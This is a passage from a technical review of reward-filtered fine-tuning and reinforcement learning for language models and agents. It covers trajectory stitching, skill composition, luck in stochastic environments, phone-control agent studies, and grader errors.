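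Other fixes change the labels or the network. Zhou and colleagues cite several methods that replace the recorded returns with higher estimated ones, so that a good step in a bad attempt gets a good label. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds a training objective to change how the network represents situations. Slinko and colleagues do something similar for language models by filtering individual steps, keeping the good ones from failed software repairs.

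### Why text responses never meet again

Two of the courier's walks can meet at the market square because her situation is only the corner where she stands. In text generation, the situation is the prompt and all the text so far, so once two responses differ by a single token, they can never be in the same situation again, even if every later token is identical. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

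Exact dynamic programming therefore cannot combine parts of different recorded responses into a new one. If it uses only steps that appear in the data, each token it adds must have followed exactly the same text in at least one recorded response. The finished text is then itself a recorded response, and its reward cannot exceed the best one in the data. By contrast, if 100 recorded walks pass through the market square, dynamic programming can join any first half to any second half, which gives 10,000 combinations. With 100 different responses to one prompt, it can choose from only those 100 complete texts.

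The same would happen in the three-state example if the situation included the full history. Reaching $s_2$ from $s_0$ and reaching it from $s_1$ would then be two different situations, and dynamic programming could not transfer the value of the good action from one to the other. Defining the situation as the full history prevents stitching in text. Agents that use tools can return to the same web page or version of a file, but a model that keeps its full history in its context still has a different input each time.

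With a pass-or-fail grader, exact stitching would also add nothing on a prompt that already has a passing response, since no combination can score higher than a pass. It could help only on prompts where every sampled response failed.

### Different words for the same intermediate result

Responses that differ in wording can still reach the same intermediate result. Even when they don't, a network trained on the good steps in each could learn to use them together. Suppose a question asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. One response correctly converts 85 minutes to 1 hour and 25 minutes, but adds badly and answers 10:65. Another wrongly converts 85 minutes to 1 hour and 35 minutes, but adds this correctly to 9:40 and answers 11:15. A network that learned the conversion from the first response and the addition from the second could reach the correct answer, 11:05.

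A filter on final answers discards both responses. This matters less if other responses pass. If the second half of a solution succeeds 10% of the time after a correct first half, the filter discards 90% of the correct first halves. The remaining 10% still train the model to begin correctly, so the filter wastes data but doesn't teach the wrong opening. If no response passes, the model learns nothing from the correct first halves.

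Policy gradient methods that grade only the final answer also treat the good and bad parts of a response alike. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so when a correct first half is followed by a wrong ending, both become less likely. A network that estimates the value of partial responses could do better if it gave similar values to differently worded texts that had reached the same point. This would require generalisation, which imitation can also use.

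### Experiments on combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that has learned two operations separately can learn to apply one after the other. They wrote 25 functions that alter strings, for example by removing vowels or sorting the letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first worked out the functions' outputs given their definitions. They then trained it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each function did.

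In the second stage, the model practised either single functions or nested pairs, without seeing their definitions. The tests used functions left out of this stage. Yuan and colleagues compared a policy gradient method with filtered fine-tuning on the same problems. The filtered version drew fresh samples from the latest model in every round.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on three nested functions |
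|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Filtered fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Policy gradient on pairs | 64% | 27% |

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the responses to problems with three functions. After filtered training, the model ignored the nesting in most failures, often working out only one function. After policy gradient training on pairs, it never did this, and its most common error was misapplying a single function. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with three numbers, a model that already knew the basic arithmetic skills improved from about 17% to 35% after practising the nested string problems, without any policy gradient training on Countdown.

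The filtered model trained on the same problems and regularly received fresh samples, so old data cannot explain its poor result. But the methods differed in more than their use of failed attempts. Filtering used a learning rate 20 times higher and collected a whole dataset before each round, while the policy gradient method updated the model after every 16 prompts. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this filtering procedure combined skills badly, but weaker evidence that every filtering procedure would.

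A second comparison gives some idea of what goes wrong. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on chains of string replacements, where a program can check every step, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right symbol. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can combine them to turn "bae" into "a" in one step, a shortcut it had never seen. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model had to use fewer steps.

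Filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO started more slowly but kept improving and finished well ahead, especially on the hardest problems. The original model had failed all 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Both training methods led the model to invent shortcuts. With filtered fine-tuning, most of these were invalid, while with GRPO the model increasingly produced valid ones and reused them on later problems.

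Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failed attempts. GRPO makes a step more likely if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures on the same prompt. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes (50%) and 9 of the 12 failures (75%). GRPO then makes the shortcut less likely. The filter trains only on the 4 successes, half of which contain the shortcut.

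This explanation is incomplete, because ideal filtering would also make the shortcut rarer. The shortcut appeared in 69% of the original attempts (11 of 16) but only 50% of the filtered ones, so each round should reduce it further. The filter's disadvantage must therefore also depend on how the model generalises from a limited number of examples. Copying a few invalid shortcuts may teach the model to invent others.

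### Whether reinforcement learning is necessary

Policy gradient training does not always teach models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills and found that they usually failed on problems requiring both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training on separate skills gives models no incentive to practise combining them, and their own result from training on single functions supports this.

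*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues, a tension the paper notes. It used chains of arithmetic problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When the initial supervised data included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five brought large improvements. Without the two-problem chains in that data, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems. One possible explanation is return coverage, since chains of three to five are harder to solve by chance than the pairs that Yuan and colleagues used.

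Other experiments do find that skills recombine. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used similar string functions but connected them in more varied ways. Reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved accuracy at several depths of nesting. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning improved performance on tree shapes that the model had not practised, although some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

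Supervised training can also teach a model to combine skills if the examples are suitable. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write programs from 119 basic operations. The model learned to combine operations when the training programs had no shorter equivalent and the example inputs and outputs ruled out simpler programs. Neither condition was enough alone, and mixing in programs that could be simplified made the results much worse. This suggests that the poor results of filtering may come partly from the responses it keeps, since a check on the final answer doesn't show whether the model combined skills to reach it.

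In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the stitching outside the model. The model solves the parts of a problem separately, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the model trains on the joined answer to the whole problem. In one task, a small transformer that could find its way through a single room learned to plan routes through up to 13 connected rooms, adding one room each round. Training it on its own direct answers to the larger problems helped little or not at all.

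The results depended heavily on how well the model solved the parts. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms after the last round, and one that started with 79.9% averaged 19.4%. The joining rule also limited what the model could learn. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule compared the longest run in each half of the string and took the longer one, so it gave the wrong answer when a longer run crossed the join. When such a run was three symbols longer than any within the halves, the trained model's accuracy was close to zero.

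### Credit for partial solutions

Most problems do not come with a rule for joining parts of different attempts. A more general approach is to identify a good partial response and continue from it. Developers can estimate the value of a partial response by sampling continuations and measuring the share that pass the grader. They can then train on good steps from failed responses, or start new attempts from a promising opening.

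Restarting creates the shared situations that ordinary responses lack, since every continuation begins from the same text. It can also save a lot of computation. Suppose each half of a solution succeeds once in 32 tries. A complete solution then takes 1,024 attempts on average. If a reliable checker can recognise a correct first half, a complete solution takes on average 32 attempts at the first half and 32 at the second, which is about as much text as 32 complete responses.

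Without such a checker, developers have to identify the good opening by seeing whether its continuations pass. In this example, a correct opening leads to a pass only once in 32 tries, so eight continuations would all fail about 78% of the time. Step-level credit therefore works best when the rest of the problem is fairly easy, and fails when no continuation succeeds, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle.

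Chaining problems together gives some of the same benefit without grading individual steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) combines two problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. A correct final answer then suggests that the intermediate answer was correct. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. The baseline models were not trained on chains, so these gains may come from practice at combining problems as well as from better credit for the intermediate answers.

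### New combinations in later rounds

Reward-filtered fine-tuning can also produce new combinations when developers sample from the model again after each round. This resembles the repair by Zhou and colleagues, except that developers do not need to learn a simulator, because adding a token to a text has a known result. The new responses only have to use skills that the model learned from different prompts, and do not have to recombine old text.

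Suppose a problem requires two skills, and the model applies each one correctly 10% of the time, independently of the other. It solves the problem 1% of the time, so eight samples have about an 8% chance of including at least one success. Other problems in the training set require only one of the skills. If training on filtered successes from those problems raises the reliability of both skills to 40%, the model will solve the two-skill problem 16% of the time, and eight samples will have about a 75% chance of including a success. The next round can then train on complete solutions that the first round rarely produced.

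This calculation assumes that practising a skill alone makes the model equally reliable when it has to combine that skill with another. The results from *OMEGA* and from single-function training suggest it often does not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. A training set should therefore include combinations that the model can already solve occasionally. Even that was not enough for the filtered model of Yuan and colleagues, which solved only 15% of new pairs after practising on pairs and sampling afresh in every round.

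## Luck mistaken for skill in random environments

When chance affects the outcome, some bad decisions turn out well, and a learner that imitates successes copies them. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that no amount of data corrects this error. The error arises for agents that browse, call tools or talk to users, but not when a model writes a single response for a fixed grader, because then the only randomness is in the model's own choices. For such agents, filtering on whether the task actually succeeded is safer than aiming for a high score. In the ideal case, this filter cannot lower the success rate, but it may miss most of the possible improvement.

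### Separating luck from skill

The quality of a decision is the average return over everything that could follow it. For pass-or-fail rewards, this is the $Q(s,a)$ of the success-conditioning formula. An attempt can do better or worse than that average because of the policy's later random choices or random events in the environment, but only the events in the environment count as luck.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, makes this measurable. Let $\omega$ stand for the environment's random events, such as which tool calls fail, and $\xi$ for the policy's random choices. The variance of the return $R$ then splits into two parts:

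$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R\mid\omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big(\mathrm{Var}_\xi[R\mid\omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

The luck share is $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ divided by the total variance. Suppose an agent has to look up an order in a database that is down for 20% of attempts. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when the database works and never when it is down. Its overall success rate is 72%, so the variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The outages account for 0.9² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1296 of that, a luck share of 64%. Sakib points out that the rest includes cases where the policy's choices determine whether it survives a fault, so it is not pure skill.

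A model that writes single responses for a fixed grader has a luck share of zero, even if only one response in ten passes.

A large luck share does not necessarily distort the policy learned from filtered data. If the database causes one attempt in five to fail whatever the agent does, $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ both fall by a fifth and their ratio stays the same. Filtering then leaves a fifth fewer training examples, but the model learns the same policy. Serious errors occur when luck affects some actions more than others.

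### The gambling task

The simplest example from Paster and colleagues has one situation and three actions, and the behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time. The safe action always earns 1. A moderate gamble either earns 1 or loses 6, with equal probability, so it averages −2.5. A worse gamble averages about −5 and never earns exactly 1.

Now train a model to imitate the attempts that earned 1. Out of 300 attempts, 100 took the safe action and all of them earned 1. Another 100 took the moderate gamble, and 50 of those earned 1. The model therefore learns from 100 safe actions and 50 gambles, and takes the gamble a third of the time. Its average return is

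$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

This is better than the behaviour policy, which averages about −2.2, but much worse than always taking the safe action. More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned that a third of the attempts that earned 1 were gambles. Conditioning on a return of 1 leaves out the gambles that lost.

Conditioning on a higher target return can make the trained policy earn less on average than the policy that produced the data. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between a safe action that always earns 10 and a gamble that earns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. If the data contain both actions equally often, the behaviour policy averages 5.5. Only the gamble earns 100, so a model conditioned on the highest recorded return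 always takes it and averages 1.

### When a target is reliably achievable

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when this kind of imitation works. Given unlimited data and a perfect fit, the learned policy reaches a target $z$ every time if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)$$

The left side is the probability of the next situation given everything so far. The right side is the same probability among only the attempts that reached the target. The two must be equal at every step, so selecting the successful attempts must not change how the environment appears to behave. The gambling task breaks this condition because the moderate gamble pays off half the time overall, but every time among the attempts that earned 1.

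When the target is simply success, Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion:

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\text{success})=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{V(s')}{Q(s,a)}$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. Fortunate next situations appear too often among successful attempts. In text generation, each token has only one possible result, so both probabilities are 1 and the condition always holds.

### ESPER and related repairs

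The repair that Paster and colleagues propose is ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It replaces the return of each attempt with the average return of attempts in which the agent behaved similarly. The method has three steps:

1. Cluster. A neural network assigns each trajectory to a group. Its training objective favours groups that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises groups that help a second network predict what the environment does next. The penalty keeps luck out of the grouping, and the need to predict actions stops the network from putting everything in one group.
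2. Average. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. Imitate. A policy learns to predict actions as in ordinary return-conditioned imitation, but with the group's average return as its input.

In the gambling task, the groups can be the three actions, with average returns of about −5, −2.5 and 1. Asking for a return of 1 then selects only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two random games. In Connect Four, each game had a 20% chance of an opponent who never used the rightmost column. Part of the data came from a player who always used that column, a strategy that wins only against such an opponent. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the agent earned a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The data came from a random player and a trained expert. The table shows the best average return of each method, out of a maximum of 1 in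 all three tasks.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Decision Transformer's average return in Connect Four, which its text gives as at most 0.2, or 60% wins, instead of 0.80. ESPER ranks first with either figure, but the order of the other two methods depends on which is correct. In the game 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them, which the theory predicts.

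ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings because its two networks are trained against each other. Wang and colleagues review several alternatives. Q-learning Decision Transformer replaces the recorded returns with estimated values. Dichotomy of Control gives the policy a learned summary of the future that leaves out chance events. Wang and colleagues' own method trains a critic, a network that predicts an action's expected return, and penalises the policy when the expected return of its chosen action differs from the target. All of these methods use averages over many attempts to correct the label of a single attempt, so they lose some of the simplicity that made return-conditioned imitation attractive.

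### An error that no target removes

Some of these failures can be fixed easily by changing the target return. In the long-shot example, asking for a return of 10 instead of 100 selects the safe action every time. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example where no target works.

There are two actions, and the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The good action earns 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the bad action earns 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The behaviour policy takes the good action only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. With a target of 1, the learned policy takes the good action with probability

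$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The good action usually succeeds, but it is taken so rarely that it produces only as many successes as the bad action, which is common but rarely succeeds. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learned policy succeeds half the time, while always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. The only other target return, 0, makes the policy take the bad action about 99% of the time.

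This environment is nearly deterministic, since each action produces its standard result with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The error is still large because successes are almost as rare as nonstandard results. In the same paper's guarantee, the shortfall depends on $\varepsilon/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the return coverage. Here $\alpha$ is about $2\varepsilon$, so the ratio stays near one half however small $\varepsilon$ becomes.

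Wang and colleagues trained several methods on 10,000 samples from this problem, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Plain imitation, top-percent imitation and Decision Transformer all learned inferior policies. Dichotomy of Control and the critic-guided method came close to the best possible result.

### Filtering on the true outcome

In the two-action example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the behaviour policy succeeds 18% of the time and the learned policy 50%. Imitating successes misses the best policy but still improves on the behaviour policy. Russo argues that imitation lowers performance only when the selection rule is a proxy that differs from the real objective. If "success" is the real objective, exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, even in a random environment.

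For a single decision, the proof takes one line. Multiplying each action's new probability by its chance of success and adding up gives

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\frac{Q(a)}{V}\,Q(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[Q]$$

where the averages are over the behaviour policy's actions, and $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ is its original success rate. The inequality holds because the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average. Although the filter discards failures, they still affect the result, since an action that fails often leaves fewer successes to imitate. Russo shows that the same improvement holds from every situation in a longer task.

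The gambling task does not contradict this. If earning exactly 1 counts as success, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 83%. But the gambler cares about the average return, and under that definition of success a loss of 6 is no worse than a loss of 1.

Russo also describes a way to turn graded returns into a pass-or-fail outcome without changing the objective. The method scales returns to between 0 and 1, then marks each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. An attempt that earned 10 out of a possible 100 has a 10% chance of passing. The table applies this rule and two thresholds to the long-shot example, starting from equal use of both actions.

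| What counts as success | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 5.5 |
| Random marking in proportion to return | 91% | 9.2 |
| Return of at least 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Return above 10 | 0% | 1.0 |

A well-placed threshold beats the faithful rule because it separates the two actions more sharply. Raising the threshold slightly reverses the result. Russo expresses this trade-off as a ratio between the expected one-step gain from conditioning on a proxy and the gain from conditioning on the true outcome:

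$$\frac{\text{gain with proxy}}{\text{gain with true outcome}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}}{I}}\times\mathrm{Corr}(A,\tilde A)$$

$I$ measures how much the chance of success varies between actions, relative to the average chance, and $\tilde I$ measures the same for the proxy. $A$ is an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, and $\tilde A$ is its advantage under the proxy. The proxy helps if it distinguishes more strongly between actions while still ranking them roughly correctly. If the correlation between $A$ and $\tilde A$ is negative, the policy gets worse.

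His illustration has 100 actions with random rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but are volatile, often landing near 0 or 1. The other reliably earns about 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 works well because the reliable action passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. At 0.99, the reliable action passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so the filter favors volatile actions over the reliable one.

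This result should reassure developers who filter an agent's attempts by whether the task was completed, if the check is accurate. It is less reassuring for those who keep the highest-scoring attempts. *T²PO* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning an agent on attempts whose final score exceeds a threshold. The risk in that case depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from luck and how high the threshold is.

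Russo's reply does not refute the two-action example. Its returns are already 0 or 1, so no proxy is involved, yet one round of imitation still ends 40 percentage points below the best policy when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Russo himself gives an even starker case, in which two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from equal use of both, success conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement. Sampling again helps, but a fixed dataset does not allow it. In the first example, a second round would raise the success rate from 50% to 82%.

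The guarantee also assumes a perfect fit, and fitting errors do more harm in a random environment. Russo bounds the change they cause in the success rate by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess training loss and $M$ reflects the mismatch between the situations in the successful records and those that will arise under the new policy. In a deterministic environment there is no mismatch, and $M=1$.

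Suppose an agent's tool fails in a quarter of attempts, and the agent completes the task 80% of the time when the tool works and 20% when the tool fails. Out of every 100 attempts, 65 succeed on average, and only 5 of those, or about 8%, include a tool failure. The trained agent will still face a failed tool 25% of the time, so it has the fewest examples to learn from in the situations where it most needs to improve.

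### Agents that browse and use tools

Language model agents work in the kind of environment these criticisms describe. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) states that the deterministic assumption is adequate for text completion but breaks down when user replies and tool outputs enter the context. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list examples from agents that operate Android phones: advertisements and login requests pop up, search results change order, pages load only partly, and sites temporarily block access.

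Websites also change permanently. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on data from 1 to 3 June and then compared a frozen copy with one that kept learning from 7 to 11 June. The frozen copy gradually got worse, while continued training prevented the decline. Such changes can make an old success misleading even if it involved no luck.

Situations can also recur, so literal stitching is possible. DigiRL represents the situation by the last two screenshots, so the learner can recognise a phone screen that another attempt reached by a different route. An agent that keeps its full history as input still has to generalise, as in text generation. Failed attempts contain plenty to recover. Slinko and colleagues examined 20 failed software repairs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes.

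Sakib built a simulated back office to study the effect of luck on training. The agent, a 2-billion-parameter model, handles customer requests with 13 tools. In the version with tool faults, a quarter of eligible tool calls go wrong because of temporary errors, rate limits, outages, out-of-date readings or truncated lists. About three quarters of attempts include at least one fault.

Sakib trained the agent with a form of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Normally each attempt has its own random faults, so one may score higher only because its tools worked. Sakib instead gave all the attempts in a group the same schedule of faults. This reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards from $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$ to $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$. In the earlier database example, it would remove 64% of that variance.

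The benefit for training was smaller and less certain. Final success in the faulty environment was 5.1 percentage points higher on average and higher in all three runs, but the experiment missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed. Sakib also proves that less noisy comparisons between rewards do not always produce less noisy updates to the model. His results suggest that luck is a real problem for policy gradient methods too. There it acts mainly as noise, because a lucky action's failures eventually count against it.

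Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from luck without any change to their weights. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had models write a lesson from one run and use it in the next. The models chose between a more reliable tool and a less reliable one in 256 artificial settings. After the better tool had failed by chance, models with the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those given an irrelevant note. The models had access to an accurate log of the tools' reliability throughout. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no measurable effect. If weight training worked the same way, filters would have an advantage because they discard unlucky failures and keep lucky successes, but the experiment did not test weight training.

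An agent can succeed despite poor work even when the environment involves no luck. *AgentLens* (2026) uses the term "Lucky Passes" for coding agents' attempts that produced a correct patch by a poor process. They made up between 0.5% and 23.2% of successes, depending on the model. Those involving blind retries wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in the best class of attempts. A filter that checks only the final patch would keep all Lucky Passes, and a model trained on them would learn to imitate the wasted steps.

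### Filtered imitation against learned values

Two studies of phone control test filtering for such agents most directly. The agents follow instructions such as finding a product on a shopping site, and Gemini 1.5 Pro evaluates whether they succeeded. In the first study, success rates based on its evaluations differed from those based on human judgements by 2.8% on average.

DigiRL still trains by imitation, but it selects individual steps instead of whole attempts. One network predicts the chance of success from each screen. A step qualifies if its estimated advantage is high enough. This estimate combines the final result with the change in predicted success from one screen to the next. When collecting new data, DigiRL also prioritizes successes on tasks the agent usually fails. The filtered imitation baseline used the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and a similar amount of data, about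 1,500 attempts.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, went further and learned the value of each possible action, using only recorded attempts. They built on Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, who treat each complete turn as one action when learning values, while the policy still writes the turn token by token. The value network learns to make $Q(s,a)$ match

$$r+\gamma V(s')$$

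where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. When the same action sometimes leads to a loaded page and sometimes to an error, the best fit is the average of the two, which removes the luck of any single attempt. And because $V(s')$ draws on every attempt that passed through a similar screen, the same calculation can stitch attempts together. A difference between the predicted values of two successive screens, as in DigiRL, still includes the luck of that one step.

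Digi-Q turns these values into a policy by sampling 16 possible actions for each recorded screen and training the agent to imitate the one with the highest value, provided it is better than average. It does not have to try any of these actions on a phone.

The table gives success rates on test tasks. "Fresh data" means that about two thirds of the attempts came from the agent during training.

| Study and data | Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
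|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL, recorded data | Filtered imitation | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| | DigiRL | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, fresh data | Filtered imitation | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| | DigiRL | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| Digi-Q, recorded data | Filtered imitation | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| | DigiRL | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| | Digi-Q | 71.2% | 58.0% |

Filtered imitation was a strong baseline. In the DigiRL study, the original agent succeeded on less than 18% of test tasks, so filtering alone produced most of the improvement. Fresh data raised filtered imitation's score by 11 to 12 percentage points, about as much as switching to DigiRL did. On recorded shopping data, DigiRL and filtered imitation tied, and on the training tasks DigiRL did slightly worse. Each test used only 96 instructions, and Bai and colleagues repeated the runs with fresh data only twice, so small differences mean little. Scores from the two studies are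 also hard to compare because some shopping sites had begun to block agents by the time of the second.

Digi-Q's advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points over filtered imitation is harder to dismiss. On the shopping tasks, Bai and colleagues tested which parts of the method were responsible. When they trained the value network on the final results of individual attempts instead of on the values of the next screens, success fell from 58.0% to 37.5%. They attribute the drop to noise in individual results. Luck or missed stitching could explain the drop, but the policy's own random choices also make results noisy, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

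The same tests show that a poor value estimate can be worse than none. Filtered imitation reached 43.8%, beating both the version trained on final results and a version whose value network used an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which reached 31.9%. That model was not sensitive enough to the proposed action, so Bai and colleagues first had to train it to predict whether an action would change the screen. Results also depended on how the values were used. With the same value network, a policy gradient reached 37.5%, while imitating only the recorded actions, weighted by their advantage, reached 19.4%, below the 25.0% of the policy that had collected the data.

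### Learning to recover

Both lines of work suggest that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning for agents comes from better recovery after something goes wrong. When human annotators sorted the agents' failures by type in the DigiRL study, the most consistent reduction was in failures to recover from a mistake, such as ending up on the wrong search page.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured this more precisely. They put a Qwen3-4B model, before and after GRPO training, into the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each version. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they could calculate the exact value of every action by dynamic programming. In a coding task, they scored each action by the share of unit tests its code passed.

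The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in the coding task, so its individual decisions were, if anything, slightly worse. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it chose better actions in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases, and it succeeded more often from those situations (51.3% versus 38.6% in the game, and 38.5% versus 22.9% in the coding task). Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had few turns left to recover.

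These experiments compared GRPO with an untrained model, so they do not show how much filtering would have taught the model about recovering from setbacks. The calculation with the failing tool suggests that a single round of filtering would teach less, because successful attempts contain relatively few setbacks. Later rounds should provide more examples of recovery if the agent gets better at recovering.

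More accurate credit for individual steps helped in FrozenLake, where the exact value of each step was available. Rewarding steps by those values made the agent more reliable when turns were limited, and so did GiGPO, a policy gradient method that assigns credit to individual steps. BFCL, a test of tool calling, has no exact values to learn from. There, GiGPO and PPO, a policy gradient method that uses learned value estimates, both did about as well as plain GRPO. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that PPO has been at a disadvantage in such tasks because most versions estimate a value for every token, and proposes estimating one for every turn, as ArCHer does.

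Filtering and reinforcement learning are often successive stages of the same training. *T²PO* first fine-tunes the original Qwen3 model on its own high-scoring attempts, which reduces malformed actions and makes the later reinforcement learning more stable. Too much fine-tuning weakens the model's reasoning and hinders the reinforcement learning, so this stage is limited to at most five passes over the filtered data.

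## Lucky answers and grader errors in single responses

A grader that is a fixed program always gives the same response the same mark, but a response can still pass when it shouldn't. The model may have guessed the right option, or the grader may accept a certain kind of wrong answer. Other graders, such as people, can also approve a response once and reject it the next time. These cases differ in whether the same response would pass again and whether the same method would pass on a new problem.

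| Reason for passing | Same text, graded again | Same method, new problem | Over several rounds of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | passes | usually fails | fades if sound reasoning passes more often |
| Random grader error | may fail | may fail | fades |
| Systematic grader error | passes | passes | stays or spreads |

### Guesses that happen to be right

Suppose the answer to a multiple-choice question is C. A response that guesses C passes every time, and on this one prompt the success-conditioning formula treats the guess the same as a proof. The model could learn to answer C whenever it sees this question, but it can't learn from the guess why C is right. The habit of guessing carries over to other questions, where it works only a quarter of the time. Across many prompts, the hidden answer acts like a random event in the environment, and correct guesses resemble the winning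 bets in the gambling task.

Suppose a model reasons carefully in half its attempts and guesses among four options in the other half. Careful reasoning is right 90% of the time and guessing 25%. Out of 200 attempts, 90 careful ones and 25 guesses pass, so 22% of the training examples are guesses. If the model learns to guess as often as guesses appear in its training examples, each round multiplies the ratio of guesses to careful attempts by 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. The share of guesses falls to 7% after a second round and 2% after a third. Accuracy rises from 57.5% to 76% after one round and 85% after two.

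On a hard question, the same arithmetic favours guessing. If careful reasoning is right only 5% of the time and guesses pass five times as often, an even split between the two produces a training set that is 83% guesses. Accuracy rises from 15% to 22%, as Russo's theorem requires, but only because the model reasons less. Policy gradients also favour guessing, since it earns the higher average reward.

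Blind guessing matters much less when the answer is open-ended. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts. But a bad method can still produce the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. This works every time on 16/64, but on 13/39 crossing out the threes gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

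### How often the reasoning is faulty

Correct answers with faulty reasoning are common. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to check three other models' correct solutions to the DAPO mathematics problems, and found flaws in 20–40% of them. The problem was worst on multiple-choice questions, as the guessing calculation would suggest. The table shows what share of a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers had flawed reasoning after ordinary reinforcement learning. Human reviewers looked at only 20 answers per test, but their counts follow the same pattern.

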